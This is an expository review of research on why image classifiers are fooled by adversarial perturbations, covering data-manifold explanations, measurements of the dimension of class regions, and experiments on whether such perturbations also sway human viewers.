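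Adversarial training tries to make the classifier right inside a ball of radius ε around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that N such balls cover at most a share

N · (εᵏ/V) · π^(k/2) · Γ((D − k)/2 + 1)/Γ(D/2 + 1)

of the tube, where k is the dimension of the manifold, V is its k-dimensional volume, and Γ extends the factorial to fractions. Take a flat ten-dimensional cube with sides of length ε, in a space of 3,010 dimensions. The balls around 50,000 training images cover at most two billionths of its tube.

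Haldar and colleagues suggested that adversarial training works because the perturbed images fill every dimension and so close the gap. The balls have the full number of dimensions, but by this calculation they may fill very little of the tube. Much of adversarial training's success must therefore come from networks generalising well beyond the balls.

A classifier can also be right where it has no training examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the closest training image. In the worked example, a change in the v coordinates adds the same amount to the squared distance from both classes, so it never changes the label. The attacker still needs a step of length 1, however many extra coordinates there are. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result for training images that cover the manifold densely enough. The number of images needed grows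 exponentially with the manifold's dimension, so a training set of photographs may be too small for the guarantee to apply. The result still shows that a large codimension is not enough to make a classifier fragile. Fragility also depends on how the classifier labels points off the manifold.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Adi Shamir and two colleagues, proposes that deep networks form their decision boundaries in two stages. Early in training, the boundary moves very close to the data manifold and runs almost parallel to it, which the researchers call clinging. Later it develops shallow dimples, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. These dimples are easier to form than a boundary that cuts through the manifold between every pair of neighbouring classes, but they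 make the network's answers fragile because every image is left close to the boundary.

The model also explains why most perturbations don't resemble the target class. If the shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the manifold, an attacker who takes it does not move the image towards natural pictures of that class.

Shamir and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the manifold exactly. They turned lists of 128 numbers into points with 3,072 coordinates, trained networks on two classes of points, and divided the length of each attack step by the length of its on-manifold part. For a random step, this ratio would be about 4.9. It averaged 32.8 and 18.1 on two curved manifolds, so the attacks were much closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random steps would be. On a flat manifold with a linear division between the classes, the ratio was 1.0001,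 so the attacks stayed almost entirely on the manifold. The flat-manifold result is consistent with the proof by Melamed and colleagues, which sets a minimum slope off the manifold but no limit on the slope along it.

On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the training data and then stopped falling. This fits the clinging phase, but distance alone does not show that the boundary runs parallel to the manifold.

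For real images, the researchers approximated the manifold with an autoencoder that compressed each image to k numbers. Changing each number slightly gave k directions, which they treated as the manifold's directions near that image. They then ran ordinary attacks, attacks restricted to these directions, and attacks restricted to directions perpendicular to them. The CIFAR-10 tests covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet tests only goldfish and white sharks. The table lists average ℓ2 lengths.

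| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, D | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold directions, k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| On-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| On-manifold length ÷ unrestricted length | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Same ratio for k random directions, √(D/k) | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

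On-manifold attacks had to be about four to six times as long as ordinary ones, while attacks that avoided the manifold's directions hardly had to be longer at all. The on-manifold part of an ordinary attack accounted for only 2% to 8% of its effect on the scores, though this part was sometimes recognisable. When an attack changed an 8 into a 2, for example, the on-manifold part darkened strokes in a way that seemed to open the loops of the 8.

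The last row of the table makes these results much less striking. It applies Fawzi and colleagues' rule for an attacker restricted to random directions. On MNIST and ImageNet, the manifold directions were more useful to the attacker than random ones. They were less useful on CIFAR-10, but the on-manifold attack on that dataset took steps of length 1.2, so its average of 1.87 may be too high.

This comparison is consistent with the idea that off-manifold directions cause the errors. In the worked example, the shortest attack is 10 times as long as its on-manifold part, compared with 100 times for a random perturbation, yet off-manifold directions still provide 99% of the attack's effect. So many directions lead off the manifold that even small weights on them add up. But the results on real images give little support to the more specific claim that the boundary stays close to the manifold,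 because a boundary with no particular relation to the manifold would produce similar figures.

### Two explanations of the relabelling experiment

The model could also explain how networks learn from relabelled adversarial images. If we picture distance off the manifold as height, every natural image is at height 0. The first network's boundary passes slightly below the cats and slightly above the dogs. An attack pushes the cats down and the dogs up, to about twice as far from the manifold as the boundary. A second network then trains on these images with the labels swapped. If its boundary passes halfway between the perturbed images and the manifold, it matches the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies ordinary cats and dogs correctly.

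On this account, perturbations don't have to contain any pattern that predicts the class in natural images, since natural images all have the same height. Shamir and colleagues say their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict the one by Ilyas and colleagues, but the two differ on this point.

But many other boundaries also separate the relabelled images. In the worked example, a perturbation of length 0.2 moves an image from u = 1 to about u = 0.98, and almost all of the change is in the v coordinates. If a linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and trains on such images with swapped labels, it learns a negative weight for u, because u still predicts the swapped labels. It also learns weights for the v coordinates, but these have no effect on ordinary images, where v is always 0, so the classifier gets every ordinary image wrong.

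Real networks did better than guessing after fixed relabelling. Either training leads them back to something like the original boundary, or natural images vary in the direction of the perturbations and that variation helps to predict their class. Shamir and colleagues illustrate the first possibility with a diagram but don't measure whether the two networks' boundaries coincide. They also don't explain why perturbations transfer between networks, though they hope the shared shape of the manifold will help to explain it. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer more directly.

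In the first version of the paper, the researchers also suggest why people are not fooled. They argue that the human visual system has learned the manifold of natural images through evolution and early experience, and that it projects whatever a person sees onto that manifold, which removes any change perpendicular to it. Claim C could be true for this reason, but the researchers offer no experiment with people to support this explanation.

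### Errors on the manifold itself

A perturbation can fool a classifier without leaving the data manifold, even when the classifier makes practically no mistakes there. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) showed this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Their data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, so only one direction leads off it.

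A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack then used projected gradient descent but moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so its correct label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, even the two closest were 1.25 apart.

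The explanation resembles the one Ford and colleagues gave for Gaussian noise. If a classifier is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

in n dimensions, however the errors are arranged. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% puts the average error within 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million puts it within 0.23. The trained networks came close to these limits.

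Errors on the spheres are avoidable, however. A simpler network that squares its inputs learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited training points. With only a million, it made no errors in 20 million tests, but most of its 500 internal coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started the network at a perfect solution, further training made adversarial points reappear, because training lowers the average loss rather than the worst-case loss. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect, robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

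The spheres may be a poor model of photographs. The attack found no errors on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and most estimates put the intrinsic dimension of common image collections well below 100. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also point out that the training points sampled the spheres too thinly, whereas their own argument applies even when a classifier is perfect on the manifold. So the experiment refutes the claim that every attack must leave the manifold, but it doesn't show how ordinary attacks on photographs work.

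Stutz and colleagues searched for both kinds of attack. They built one dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew its manifold exactly. For images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated the manifolds with generative models. To make on-manifold attacks, they changed a model's internal code for an image and generated a new image from the changed code. They used a separate model for each class to try to keep the correct label the same.

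These attacks also fooled the classifiers, but they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. They changed features people can describe, such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Stutz and colleagues call them generalisation errors, because the classifier is wrong about an image that could have come from the data. Training on such images improved accuracy on ordinary test images. On the approximated manifolds, some generated images had flaws and were not strictly on the true manifold.

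Ordinary attacks on the letters left the manifold almost at right angles. When the researchers looked for the point on the manifold closest to an attacked letter, they nearly always got back the original letter. But random noise would also leave the manifold almost at right angles. If the letters have 784 coordinates and can vary in six ways, a random perturbation has about 99.6% of its length off the manifold. The attacks were also large, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255.

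A perturbation does not have to leave the manifold. Leaving it is enough to fool a classifier only if the classifier gives enough weight to the directions that lead off it, and a nearest-neighbour classifier may give them none. Attacks on standard networks typically leave the manifold, partly because almost every direction leads off it. But *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that attacks on adversarially trained networks stayed closer to the manifold, and conjectured that adversarial training removes the tilt of the decision boundary.

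### Can anyone measure the manifold of photographs?

Nobody has an exact description of the surface that natural photographs are supposed to lie near, and estimates of its dimension vary widely. The table compares the estimates by Haldar and colleagues with the number of directions Melamed and colleagues needed to capture 95% of the variance in a whole dataset, and with the number Shamir and colleagues chose for their autoencoders.

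| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local principal components | 38 | 9 | 12 |
| Distances between neighbours, two methods | 13 and 15 | 28 and 32 | 23 and 31 |
| Directions for 95% of the variance | 153 | 216 | – |
| Autoencoder | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |

The ImageNet estimates come from different classes and image sizes, so they are only roughly comparable. Estimates differ widely even for a single dataset. Local principal components suggest that photographs of ten kinds of object vary in fewer ways than handwritten digits, while the neighbour methods suggest the opposite. The variance figure describes a flat subspace containing most of the data, and a curved surface inside it could have far fewer dimensions. All the estimates are much smaller than the number of coordinates, which supports the general idea of a thin manifold, but they don't show which directions lead off it.

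This problem is serious for the autoencoders. Shamir and colleagues found that the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 on MNIST, 7.9 on CIFAR-10 and 38.8 on ImageNet, or about 2, 26 and 260 times the length of the shortest attacks. An unaltered photograph is thus much further from its reconstruction than from its adversarial copy. If the mean squared errors in the same paper are averages per colour value, they would imply smaller distances of about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distances would still be longer than the attacks.

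An autoencoder may still capture the manifold's directions better than its exact position. But if it discards a faint pattern that natural images contain, a change to that pattern will count as off-manifold. In the example of the two Gaussian clouds, a method that kept only the directions with large variance would discard the most informative coordinate and classify an attack on that coordinate as off-manifold.

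For some images, researchers can identify an off-manifold change without knowing the whole manifold. Stutz and colleagues note that certain background pixels in images of handwritten characters never vary, so any change to them leaves the manifold. Every pixel varies in photographs, so researchers would instead have to show that a particular faint combination of pixels never varies among natural photographs, and existing estimates of the manifold are too coarse for that.

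## How much of image space does a classifier assign to one class?

Anyone with a copy of a classifier can check which class it assigns to any point in pixel space. Researchers can therefore study the region assigned to a class directly, even where it contains no natural images, whereas nobody can measure the surface that natural photographs lie near. Salvatore and colleagues studied these class regions in March 2026 and concluded that they are the root cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their view, a standard classifier's region for "cat" extends through so much of pixel space that any picture, even one of a dog, lies very close to it.

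To sample a region, they start from an image of pure random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that makes the class more probable:

x ← clip(x + α∇log p(c|x)),

where c is the class, α is the step size, and clip moves any colour value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit. The search stops once p(c|x) exceeds 0.9. It is a targeted attack without a norm bound, on an image that shows nothing to begin with. With a standard classifier, the result still looks like noise.

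### Two ways to count dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of each region from such samples. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁ to λ_D of the samples along D directions at right angles to one another, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix:

d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

Two eigenvalues of 1 give 2²/2 = 2. Eigenvalues of 1 and 0.1 give 1.1²/1.01, or about 1.2, so a direction with little variation adds little to the total.

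The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, a fraction μ^(−d) of the samples have a second distance more than μ times the first. For example, the second distance is more than double the first for half the samples on a line and about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions. A reliable estimate needs exponentially more samples as the dimension grows, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. The large values in the last column below are therefore lower bounds.

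| | Natural images, participation ratio | Class region, participation ratio | Natural images, neighbour distances | Class region, neighbour distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 10 | 3,060 of 3,072 | 20 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 10 | 250 | 24 | 150 |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 20 | over 130,000 of 150,528 | – | – |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 20 | over 135,000 of 150,528 | 45 | 3,450 |

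CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so its regions are defined by phrases. The region for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" contains every image whose internal features have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with those of the phrase. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension. Ordinary photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple description, so these regions exclude most of the photographs that the phrases describe.

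Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower dimension, and a smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment". Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so they infer that a network confidently gives exponentially many images labels that no person would.

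A high dimension doesn't guarantee a large volume, however. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so no image can be in two classes' regions at a threshold of 0.9. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 regions therefore fills, on average, at most a tenth of image space.

### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise?

The samples begin as noise, which varies equally in every direction. If the search changes them only slightly, their participation ratio will be high whatever the shape of the region. For N images of independent random noise, the expected value is about

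D/(1 + D/N).

Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million samples. A million images of pure noise, with no classifier involved, would give an estimated dimension of about 3,063 at the CIFAR-10 image size and about 131,000 at the ImageNet size, almost exactly the figures for the standard networks.

We can infer little about the region's shape from the measured dimension of 3,060, because it depends on where the searches started. If every search had started from the same plain grey image, with no added randomness, all the samples would have been identical and the measured dimension of the same region would have been zero. The result does show that the search could reach the region from noise images scattered all over pixel space without moving them far.

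An earlier experiment, reported in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem. It started from training images of other classes and searched only within a random flat slice of pixel space. Flat objects generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space, which is why two planes in a room almost always meet but two lines almost always miss. So if a slice needs d dimensions to reach a region reliably, the region has about D − d dimensions, where D is the dimension of pixel space (3,072 for CIFAR-10). For a standard CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than about 70 dimensions were enough to reach a probability of 50% for any class, which puts every region above 3,000 dimensions. Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies, but the methods differ enough that the agreement is still useful evidence.

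In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues also started from photographs. They moved a picture of a goose step by step towards a picture of a terrier. At each step they removed the part of the movement that would have changed the network's confidence in "goose", and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final image looked like the terrier, but a standard ResNet-50 still classified it as a goose with high confidence. They repeated this with about 1,000 source photographs, each paired with five targets. The difference between the final image and the target photograph typically had a length of about 3.1. For comparison, a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 can have a length of up to 12.2 in images of that size. Along the straight lines from the source photographs to the final images,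 the network's confidence in the original class averaged 96%. The region assigned to one class can therefore extend without a break from photographs of that class to images very close to photographs of quite different things.

An attacker also does not need gradients to find noise that a network labels confidently. *SPOOF* (2025) changed pixels at random and kept the changes that raised the classifier's confidence. Current classifiers gave the resulting unrecognisable images high-confidence labels, and fooling the transformer ViT-B/16 took far fewer attempts than fooling the convolutional networks. Training the classifiers further on such images sometimes delayed the attack but rarely prevented it.

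### What should a class region be compared with?

The figure of 10 to 20 dimensions describes only photographs that somebody took, not every image that people would recognise. If faint random noise is added to a photograph of a cat, people still see a cat, whatever the direction of the noise. The set of images that people confidently call "cat" therefore extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions, so it has the full dimension, as the network's set does. Unlike the network, people reject images that are pure noise. Salvatore and colleagues' samples show this difference, but comparing dimensions exaggerates it, because the comparison is between photographs alone and everything the network accepts.

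Even the dimension of the photographs is uncertain. In a 2022 appendix, Fort and colleagues reported a participation ratio of about 260 for a single CIFAR-10 class, 26 times the later figure. The later figure is more believable, because they also reported in the same appendix that 98 directions hold 90% of a class's variance, which limits the participation ratio to about 121. If 260 were right, the most robust networks would already match natural images.

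### From dimension to distance

To connect dimension with vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the class region with a solid d-dimensional ellipsoid, placed at random in D dimensions. If R is the root mean square of its radii, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The second covers the distance left in the other directions if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. With radii drawn evenly between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3. For d = 20, the formula gives a distance of 509, close to the 512 expected between two random images. For d = 3,060, it gives about 13.

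The paper reports a fall from about 500 to about 50, whereas the derivation gives 13. The two differ because the derivation treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R and so ignores the ellipsoid's short axes, where a random image sticks out furthest. Calculating the distance to the ellipsoid itself gives about 53 for d = 3,060, in line with the simulation.

The correction matters because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 has a length of at most about 1.7. The ellipsoid was meant to resemble a standard network's region, and its radii were chosen to give it roughly the same estimated volume, but the usual attack would be far too small to reach it. The model explains why a high-dimensional region is closer than a low-dimensional one, but not why it is close enough for an imperceptible perturbation to reach.

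Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone doesn't determine distance. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" if its average colour value exceeds a limit that only one random noise image in a million passes. A typical noise image is then about 1.4 away from the "bright" region, because raising every colour value by about 6 of its 255 steps is enough to reach it. The region is therefore close to almost every noise image, even though it contains very few of them. If the limit were raised to an average of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance would grow to about 11, far beyond the usual bound, but the region would still have all 3,072 dimensions. Sampling the region by starting from noise would still give a participation ratio near 3,060, since the search would brighten every sample in much the same way and leave the random differences between them.

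### Does a lower dimension make a network robust?

For real networks, Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the search moved from its starting point. The average squared distance was about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Most of these searches started from noise, whereas an attacker starts from a photograph. When the researchers repeated the test for the truck class with photographs of things other than trucks, the distances were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise across the networks, so starting from noise probably doesn't distort this comparison much.

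But low dimension could instead be a result of robustness. Adversarial training makes a network's answer change less when the image changes slightly. The search then has to move further from the starting noise before the probability reaches 0.9, so the noise makes up less of the final image. If the search also adds similar patterns to many samples, the participation ratio falls. The correlation between dimension and distance would then come partly from how the samples are made. Testing whether low dimension causes robustness would require changing dimension directly, and none of the 18 networks had been trained to reduce it.

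The 0.9 threshold also makes the comparison between standard and robust networks uneven. When they classify a test image correctly, standard networks often assign the class a probability of at least 95%, while robust ones assign 60% to 70%. A typical photograph of a cat is therefore inside the standard network's region for "cat" but outside the robust network's. An attacker only has to make a wrong class more probable than the right one, which may take far less than 90%, so for a robust network the distance to the wrong class's region can greatly exceed the distance to the decision boundary.

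One of the networks had a robust accuracy of 43.2%, yet its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that robustness requires a low dimension. Much of the gain in robustness over a standard network can evidently come before the measured dimension is close to that of natural images. In the most robust networks, people could recognise some samples from the few classes with the lowest dimension, such as horses and dogs. But the main directions of variation in those classes' regions matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

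Fort and colleagues had found the opposite correlation among standard networks of different widths. Those with higher-dimensional regions lost less accuracy to random noise, blur and other ordinary damage. The dimension was also higher for wider networks and larger training sets, and training on random labels lowered it. These tests didn't include adversarial perturbations, so they don't contradict the 2026 result, but they make it hard to treat high dimension as a defect in itself.

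Results from Balasubramanian and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training doesn't shrink class regions in every respect. They measured each network's confidence across triangles with a source photograph at one corner and two of their altered images at the others. For a standard ResNet-50, confidence stayed within 0.1 of the source's at 51% of the points. For an adversarially trained one, the share was 79%. A small transformer showed the reverse, with 67% after standard training and 43% after adversarial training. The triangles also differed between networks, and a flat slice can't reveal the dimension of a whole region.

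### Improbable images inside the wrong region

An image can lie where natural images are rare, as in claim B, and still be well inside the classifier's region for the wrong class. The noise samples are an extreme example. Such improbable images make up almost all of a class region.

A classifier can therefore confidently label an image even if the image has low probability. Low probability also doesn't determine which label the image gets, as Song and colleagues showed in their test with random noise.

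The wrong regions near a photograph are also broader than the "pockets" of the original explanation. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the nearest decision boundary in up to 50 directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in random directions between those they had found. For the standard network, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the 50th direction. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and moved it further away, so that perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th direction. Fifty directions are under 2% of the total, and the search selected them for being close, so the boundary may be much further away in most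 directions.

Walter et al. (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, likewise found that adversarial images often lie in large, flat regions where the network assigns the wrong class with high confidence. An adversarial image can therefore lie far enough inside the wrong class that a slight change would not restore the correct label.

Part of the region a classifier assigns to a class may have little connection with natural images of that class. Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines through image space between attacked photographs and ordinary photographs of the target class. A standard ResNet-50 confidently assigned the target class at both ends, but its median confidence in that class fell to nearly zero in between.

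## Do adversarial perturbations influence people?

The strictest form of claim C predicts that a perturbation computed to make a classifier answer "cat" will not make people any more likely to answer "cat". This is hard to test because people name most perturbed photographs correctly, so only asking them what a picture shows could miss a weak influence. Researchers have therefore made the pictures hard to see, restricted the possible answers, or asked people to compare two perturbed versions of one picture.

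### Brief glimpses of strongly perturbed pictures

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed every picture to mask it. The viewer then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered pictures, so a small influence can show up in their answers. The brain also has little time to send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, so its processing should be more like that of the networks, which had no such feedback.

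"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" (Elsayed et al., 2018) computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. A layer in front of each network blurred the image as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the usual limit. People could see the perturbation, but without a time limit they could generally still name the object.

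As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture. A flipped perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks that were not used to compute them on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

Most people were less accurate with upright noise than with flipped noise. Many took part in more than one of the three tasks, and the difference appeared in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported the experiment again in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and estimated that the upright noise raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control.

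The control rules out the possibility that any noise of this strength would have the same effect. But upright noise might hide more of the edges that distinguish a dog from a cat than flipped noise does. When 50 people did the cat–dog task without a time limit, they still made more errors with upright noise (13.5%) than with flipped noise (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

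Elsayed and colleagues ran a better test of this. They perturbed pictures of other things, such as an airplane, towards "cat" or "dog" with a bound of 40/255, and made people choose between those two wrong answers. If the perturbation only hid parts of the airplane, it would give people no reason to prefer "dog". In all three tasks, people chose the attack's target class more than half the time. The bias was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

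Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons people with unlimited time get the pictures right. Feedback within the brain may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other perturbations that nobody can find by attacking networks without feedback. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Guessing a classifier's answer

Zhou and Firestone instead told people that a machine had named each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the name it gave. Many of the pictures were "fooling" patterns, which a network confidently labels as objects. Like the noise samples from class regions, these patterns were generated from scratch rather than made from photographs. Other pictures began with a real object: handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered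 textures.

The table gives the average percentage of pictures on which people chose the network's label. The figures come from a reanalysis by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Pictures | Possible answers | Agreement with the network | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 74.2 | 50.0 |
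| Fooling patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 61.6 | 50.0 |
| Fooling patterns, with all labels shown | 48 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| The same patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Perturbed digits | 9 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a noisy corner | 2 | 73.5 | 50.0 |
| Objects with altered textures | 2 | 59.6 | 50.0 |

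Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance would predict, which was around 90% in the two tests with 48 labels. As Dujmović and colleagues point out, a person who matches the network on two pictures out of 48 counts towards that figure as much as one who matches it on all 48. If people chose labels without seeing the pictures, the figure would still be about 45%. All 335 people in those two tests agreed with the network on fewer than half the pictures.

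Dujmović and colleagues then gave people alternative labels that might also fit the pattern. For example, the network classifies one pattern containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. People were offered "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which might show such a curve. Over ten patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were chosen randomly. Guessing would give 25%. The network's confidence in its label was over 99%, even though its output covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

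Agreement also depended on which pattern was used. For each class, a separate group of people saw five patterns that the network classified with the same confidence, and picked the one that looked most like the class and the one that looked least like it. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar patterns and below chance for the least similar.

These results depend partly on the alternative labels, which the researchers chose to appeal to people. When they did the same with 20 patterns that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement with the networks fell below chance because people preferred the alternatives. Despite the near-chance figure, the patterns do carry some information for people, who can use them to narrow down the possible labels but not to settle on one as a network does.

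Dujmović and colleagues made another set of patterns by starting with random static and using gradients to change it until AlexNet or ResNet-18 confidently assigned it a class. People did no better than guessing when asked which of three such pictures contained, say, a penguin, and no single picture gave a result significantly above chance. Zhou and Firestone's static had been easier, perhaps because it came from an evolutionary search and sometimes showed a small central shape on close inspection.

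Firestone was one of the reviewers of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. According to the published review, the 2019 study had the modest aim of refuting an earlier claim that fooling patterns are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Average agreement above chance is enough for that, even if it is low. I think the review is right about this, but that doesn't settle how similarly people and networks recognise objects.

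### Why a correct guess is not the same as seeing the class

A person can pick "volcano" from a short list because a picture contains an orange curve, even if they don't see a volcano. Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess the machine's label for an altered digit and didn't let them choose the original digit, so a person who plainly saw a 4 had to name another digit. If they correctly guessed 7, the changed pixels probably looked a little like part of a 7, but the picture still looked like a 4.

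The wording of the question seems to matter less than the list of answers. Agreement stayed at 10% when Zhou and Firestone stopped mentioning a machine and asked "What is this?", but people still had to choose one of the 48 labels. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to a ten-way test because, without one, lucky guesses count as recognition once the noise has destroyed most of the information.

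None of these tests used faint noise spread over a whole photograph. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture, even with only two answers to choose from.

### Comparing two versions of the same picture

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations closer to those that fool classifiers. They showed people two perturbed versions of one photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Since both versions show the same object, such as a vase, any consistent preference has to come from the difference between the perturbations.

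The researchers used perturbation bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Each perturbation had to work against six networks together. The search also rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at random so that the perturbation would work on different screens and at different viewing distances. Each participant answered 104 questions online. Eight had an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded people who failed them.

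The table describes three of the experiments. The bias is the percentage of trials in which people chose the expected picture, minus 50, averaged over all four bounds.

| | People | The two pictures | Bias, 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 389 | A cat perturbed to be more cat-like, and the same cat perturbed to be less cat-like | 3 to 5 points |
| Experiment 3 | 396 | A vase perturbed towards "cat", and the same vase with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
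| Experiment 4 | 389 | A vase perturbed towards "cat", and the same vase perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

Each experiment used four target classes or pairs of classes, and the bias was reliable in all twelve cases. It grew with the size of the perturbation but was already present at 2/255. In Experiment 4, people's choices matched the smallest perturbations on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations.

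### What the controls rule out

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural one, since one picture of a cat can reasonably look more cat-like than another. But a perturbation might make the cat less cat-like just by blurring it, in which case people would agree with the networks for an uninteresting reason.

Experiment 3 compares a perturbation with its mirror image, so the amount of noise and its statistics are the same in both pictures. The noise may still be easier to see in one of them, because visibility depends on the image underneath. In a separate test, people found the unmirrored versions more distorted. The researchers checked whether this difference explained people's choices in Experiment 3 and concluded that it didn't.

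Experiment 4 deals with both problems by using two questions about the same pair. In some blocks of trials people chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always prefers the sharper picture, or always avoids the more distorted one, will choose the same picture for both questions, agree with the networks once and disagree once, and score 50% overall. People can score above 50% only if their answers depend on the question. The drawback is that the task is strange, because neither vase looks like a cat, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

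Veerabadran and colleagues also found no sign that a few unusual pictures had produced the result in Experiment 4, or that the most conspicuous perturbations had the largest effect. When they shuffled the data, the effects disappeared.

The experiment doesn't establish that people saw a hint of a cat. For example, a perturbation towards "clock" might add a few faint curves, and a person choosing between "clock" and "elephant" could pick "clock" because of the curves, without any impression of a clock. Dujmović and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for the fooling patterns. Even then, the perturbation would contain something that people associate with one class more than the other.

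### Perturbations from self-attention networks

The same team compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks, such as vision transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of an image at every step. The two kinds had the same training data and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 86.3% and 86.6%.

In a version of Experiment 4, people's choices matched the convolutional networks' perturbations 51.5% of the time and the self-attention networks' 52.5%. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

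Experiment 5 compared the two kinds directly. People saw two pictures perturbed towards "cat" at 16/255, one using convolutional networks and the other using self-attention networks, and chose the more cat-like one. The 396 participants preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points.

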